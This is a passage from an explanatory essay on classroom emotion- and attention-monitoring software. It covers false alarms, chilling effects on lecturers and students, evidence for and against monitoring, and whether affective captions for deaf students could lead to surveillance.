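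Daily use makes the problem worse. If errors were independent from day to day, about 400 of the 980 pupils who weren't in distress would get at least one false alarm in a five-day week. But the software would probably misread some pupils repeatedly, as the aggression detector did with the two girls. In the extreme case, the same 98 pupils would get a false alarm every day, and their teachers might start to believe the alarms.

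The same detector's alarms would be right much more often in a small group of pupils whom teachers had already referred to a counsellor. If 20 of 100 such pupils were in distress, it would flag 18 correctly and eight wrongly, so 69% of its alarms would be right. False alarms are therefore a stronger argument against screening everyone than against using software to help assess a child somebody is already worried about.

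### Careful lecturers and students who look up

People sometimes avoid harmless behaviour because they fear how someone might use a record of it. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it can happen even if nobody looks at the record. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism drew fewer readers after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal.

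Han Yanyan, a university lecturer in southern China, told Sixth Tone that cameras in her classroom changed how she taught. She used to open a new course with a joke. In September 2026, she arrived to find cameras around the room and didn't know what the system would store or whether it would affect her annual review. She dropped the jokes, kept to the textbook in case the system flagged a spontaneous remark as off-topic, and second-guessed every sentence. She also kept interrupting herself to tell students to look at her.

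Her anxiety eased after several months, when she noticed nobody had disciplined any of her colleagues over the data. This suggests part of the effect came from uncertainty, which the university could have reduced by explaining the rules. But she still couldn't ignore the cameras completely. Her account is one person's experience, and a study would need to compare similar classes with and without cameras to show how common it is.

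Students also adapt to being monitored. 光明日报 quotes Li Mingliang, a professor in Tianjin, who describes their looking up as "performed", with the teacher designing the interaction, the students raising their heads and the managers collecting the data. Another researcher, Gao Ming, says that teachers warn students when an inspection begins and that students lift their heads as the camera passes. He argues that the heads-up rate then measures how well people respond to monitoring.

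This is evidence that people perform a posture, but there is less evidence that they perform emotions. One pupil at the Hangzhou school told reporters in 2018 that he no longer dared to let his mind wander, and a deaf student in the webcam study expected deaf people who knew about the software to act differently. A classroom dashboard could put pressure on pupils to look interested, like the pressure on workers that Roemmich and colleagues identified, but no study described here has measured whether it does.

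If pupils learned to look cheerful for a camera, those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do it well. A dashboard meant to find unhappy children could then become less useful for those children, even as the class average improved.

### The case for monitoring

A teacher with 30 pupils can easily miss a quiet one who has become withdrawn, and a lecturer with 200 students can't see most of their faces. Software doesn't get tired or have favourites, and supporters hope it could get help to pupils sooner and show teachers when students haven't understood an explanation.

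Part of the case for monitoring concerns attendance. A philosophy lecturer told 中国新闻周刊 that an electronic sign-in had shown three students absent from his class, but an inspector called the names and found ten missing. His classes usually have 50 to 100 students, and he said he had no time to check the register three times per lesson. An automatic headcount would help him without analysing anyone's mood.

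There is less evidence for broader benefits. In *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, an opinion piece for the business news outlet Yicai, 何 (2026) reports that a Chinese university said attendance rose by 16% and students' attention by 14% after it introduced a monitoring system. Attendance may well have risen, but the attention figure is harder to interpret. If the system measured attention by raised heads, students could improve the figure just by looking up. A fair test would randomly assign some classes to monitoring and measure what students had learned with an exam that the system couldn't influence.

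The evidence is stronger for giving teachers feedback, at least when it is based on words. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Dora Demszky and colleagues gave instructors on an online programming course automatic feedback from transcripts of their lessons. The feedback led instructors to build on what students had said 13% more often. Only the instructors received it, and the software did not estimate anyone's emotions. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe similar new features in its classroom software, which separate teachers' speech from students' and measure how long each group talks.

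Emotion is harder to detect usefully. *In Search of Negative Moments*, a 2023 study, searched 957 classroom videos, each 20 minutes long, for moments when teachers were negative towards pupils. These moments were rare and hard to find by hand, so automatic detection would have been valuable. But the emotion, speech and text tools the researchers tried had only limited ability to find them without human help. The researchers thought combining software with human reviewers was more promising.

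A teacher who wants to know how pupils feel can also ask them. The EmoSense platform in Singapore combines facial expression analysis with students' own reports of feelings such as curiosity, confusion and boredom, according to NTU Singapore's *Local AI Technology Makes Student Emotions Visible, Helping Teachers Refine Teaching Strategies* (2026). Its developers could test whether the facial analysis adds anything useful to the reports. A teacher might learn from a short anonymous poll that half the class is confused, and pupils could choose not to answer. A poll will miss a pupil who is hiding distress, though a camera may miss them too.

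How the school uses the information matters as much as how it collects it. *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？* (刘, 2026), a comment in the newspaper Wenhui Bao, distinguishes using data to find a problem worth investigating from using them to judge someone. If half a class looks down for ten minutes, the lecturer can remember that they were solving an exercise. A manager who sees only a percentage lacks that context and needs much stronger evidence before drawing a conclusion. By this standard, private feedback to a lecturer is easier to defend than a department ranking based on the same data.

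### Whether captions for deaf students lead to monitoring

Some of the equipment for classroom monitoring would also produce affective captions. The worry that a university will start with captions and end with surveillance is an argument about function creep:

1. To provide affective captions, a university has to put microphones and an emotion model in its lecture rooms.
2. Once it has done so, it can monitor lecturers and students at little extra cost.
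3. Managers have lasting reasons to want this information, such as teaching reviews, complaints and rankings.
4. Each new use looks like a small change, so the people it affects rarely get a chance to object in time.
5. Affective captions are therefore likely to lead to monitoring.
6. Universities should therefore not provide them.

The first premise is true of a system built into the room but not of an app on a student's phone. If the phone does all the processing and keeps nothing, the university gets neither an emotion model nor any data.

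Other equipment provides good evidence for the second premise. A Texas school district looked for sensors to stop pupils vaping and chose the Halo, an earlier version of the device that later listened for aggression. The district learned only afterwards that the sensor had multiple uses, according to *Beyond vape detection*, an article from the security industry association ASIS. In the UK, Schools Week's *Schools install toilet sensors that actively listen to pupils* reports that schools have installed sensors in toilets that can listen for chosen keywords, and that one seller says its customers can also "monitor staff" to deal with bullying by colleagues.

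Nanjing University is a less convincing example of monitoring being added later. It gave live streaming, teaching across campuses and replays as goals of the refit, but the tender already listed facial recognition and heads-up rates. Anyone who wants to prevent monitoring should therefore read the tender as well as watch for later changes.

The third premise is plausible almost everywhere. *智慧教室不能沦为课堂监控工具* (2026), a comment in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), explains why managers may come to use smart classrooms for control. Using them to improve teaching requires lecturers to redesign their courses, while counting heads is easy and suits a university that wants to look strict. Emotion tags would be easy to count too, and a department that already surveys students about each lecturer might find a chart of "irritated" moments hard to ignore.

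Events in China partly support the fourth premise. Han and Lin learned about the cameras in their classrooms only after they were installed. But Lin's colleagues got their institution to restrict access, and within days of the screenshot spreading, Nanjing University announced that it no longer counted raised heads. Once people know about a new use, they can sometimes stop it, though in Nanjing this took national publicity.

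None of these cases began with captions for deaf people, so the fifth step goes further than the evidence. The argument would also count against ordinary captions and hearing loops, which need a microphone in the room too. Few people would take those away because a manager might misuse the sound. Affective captions are riskier because they add an emotion model, but the risk of misuse is a reason to look for a safer way to provide them before deciding to refuse them.

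The usual reply to this argument is that law can keep the two uses apart. In the EU, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act would prohibit a university from using emotion tags to review lecturers, even if the article allowed a deaf student to see them, and the GDPR's purpose limitation would be a further obstacle. This reply is strong where regulators enforce the rules, but the United Kingdom and the United States have no equivalent ban. Purpose limits also depend heavily on the institution itself, because outsiders rarely see how managers use a dashboard.

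Design gives better protection, since a manager can't misuse data that never reach the university. If lecture-room equipment must do the processing, it could send each tag only to the student's screen, delete it within seconds and give administrators no way to view it. To monitor lecturers, the university would then have to buy or build something new. Staff and students would have a better chance of noticing and opposing that decision than a change in who can log in.

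Even this design can't stop people from getting used to software that infers emotion. After three years of captions that show a lecturer's tone, a dean might argue that a dashboard does the same for managers, and some lecturers might accept it more readily than before. The dean would still have to explain why managers need it, since most of them can hear the lecturer's tone themselves.
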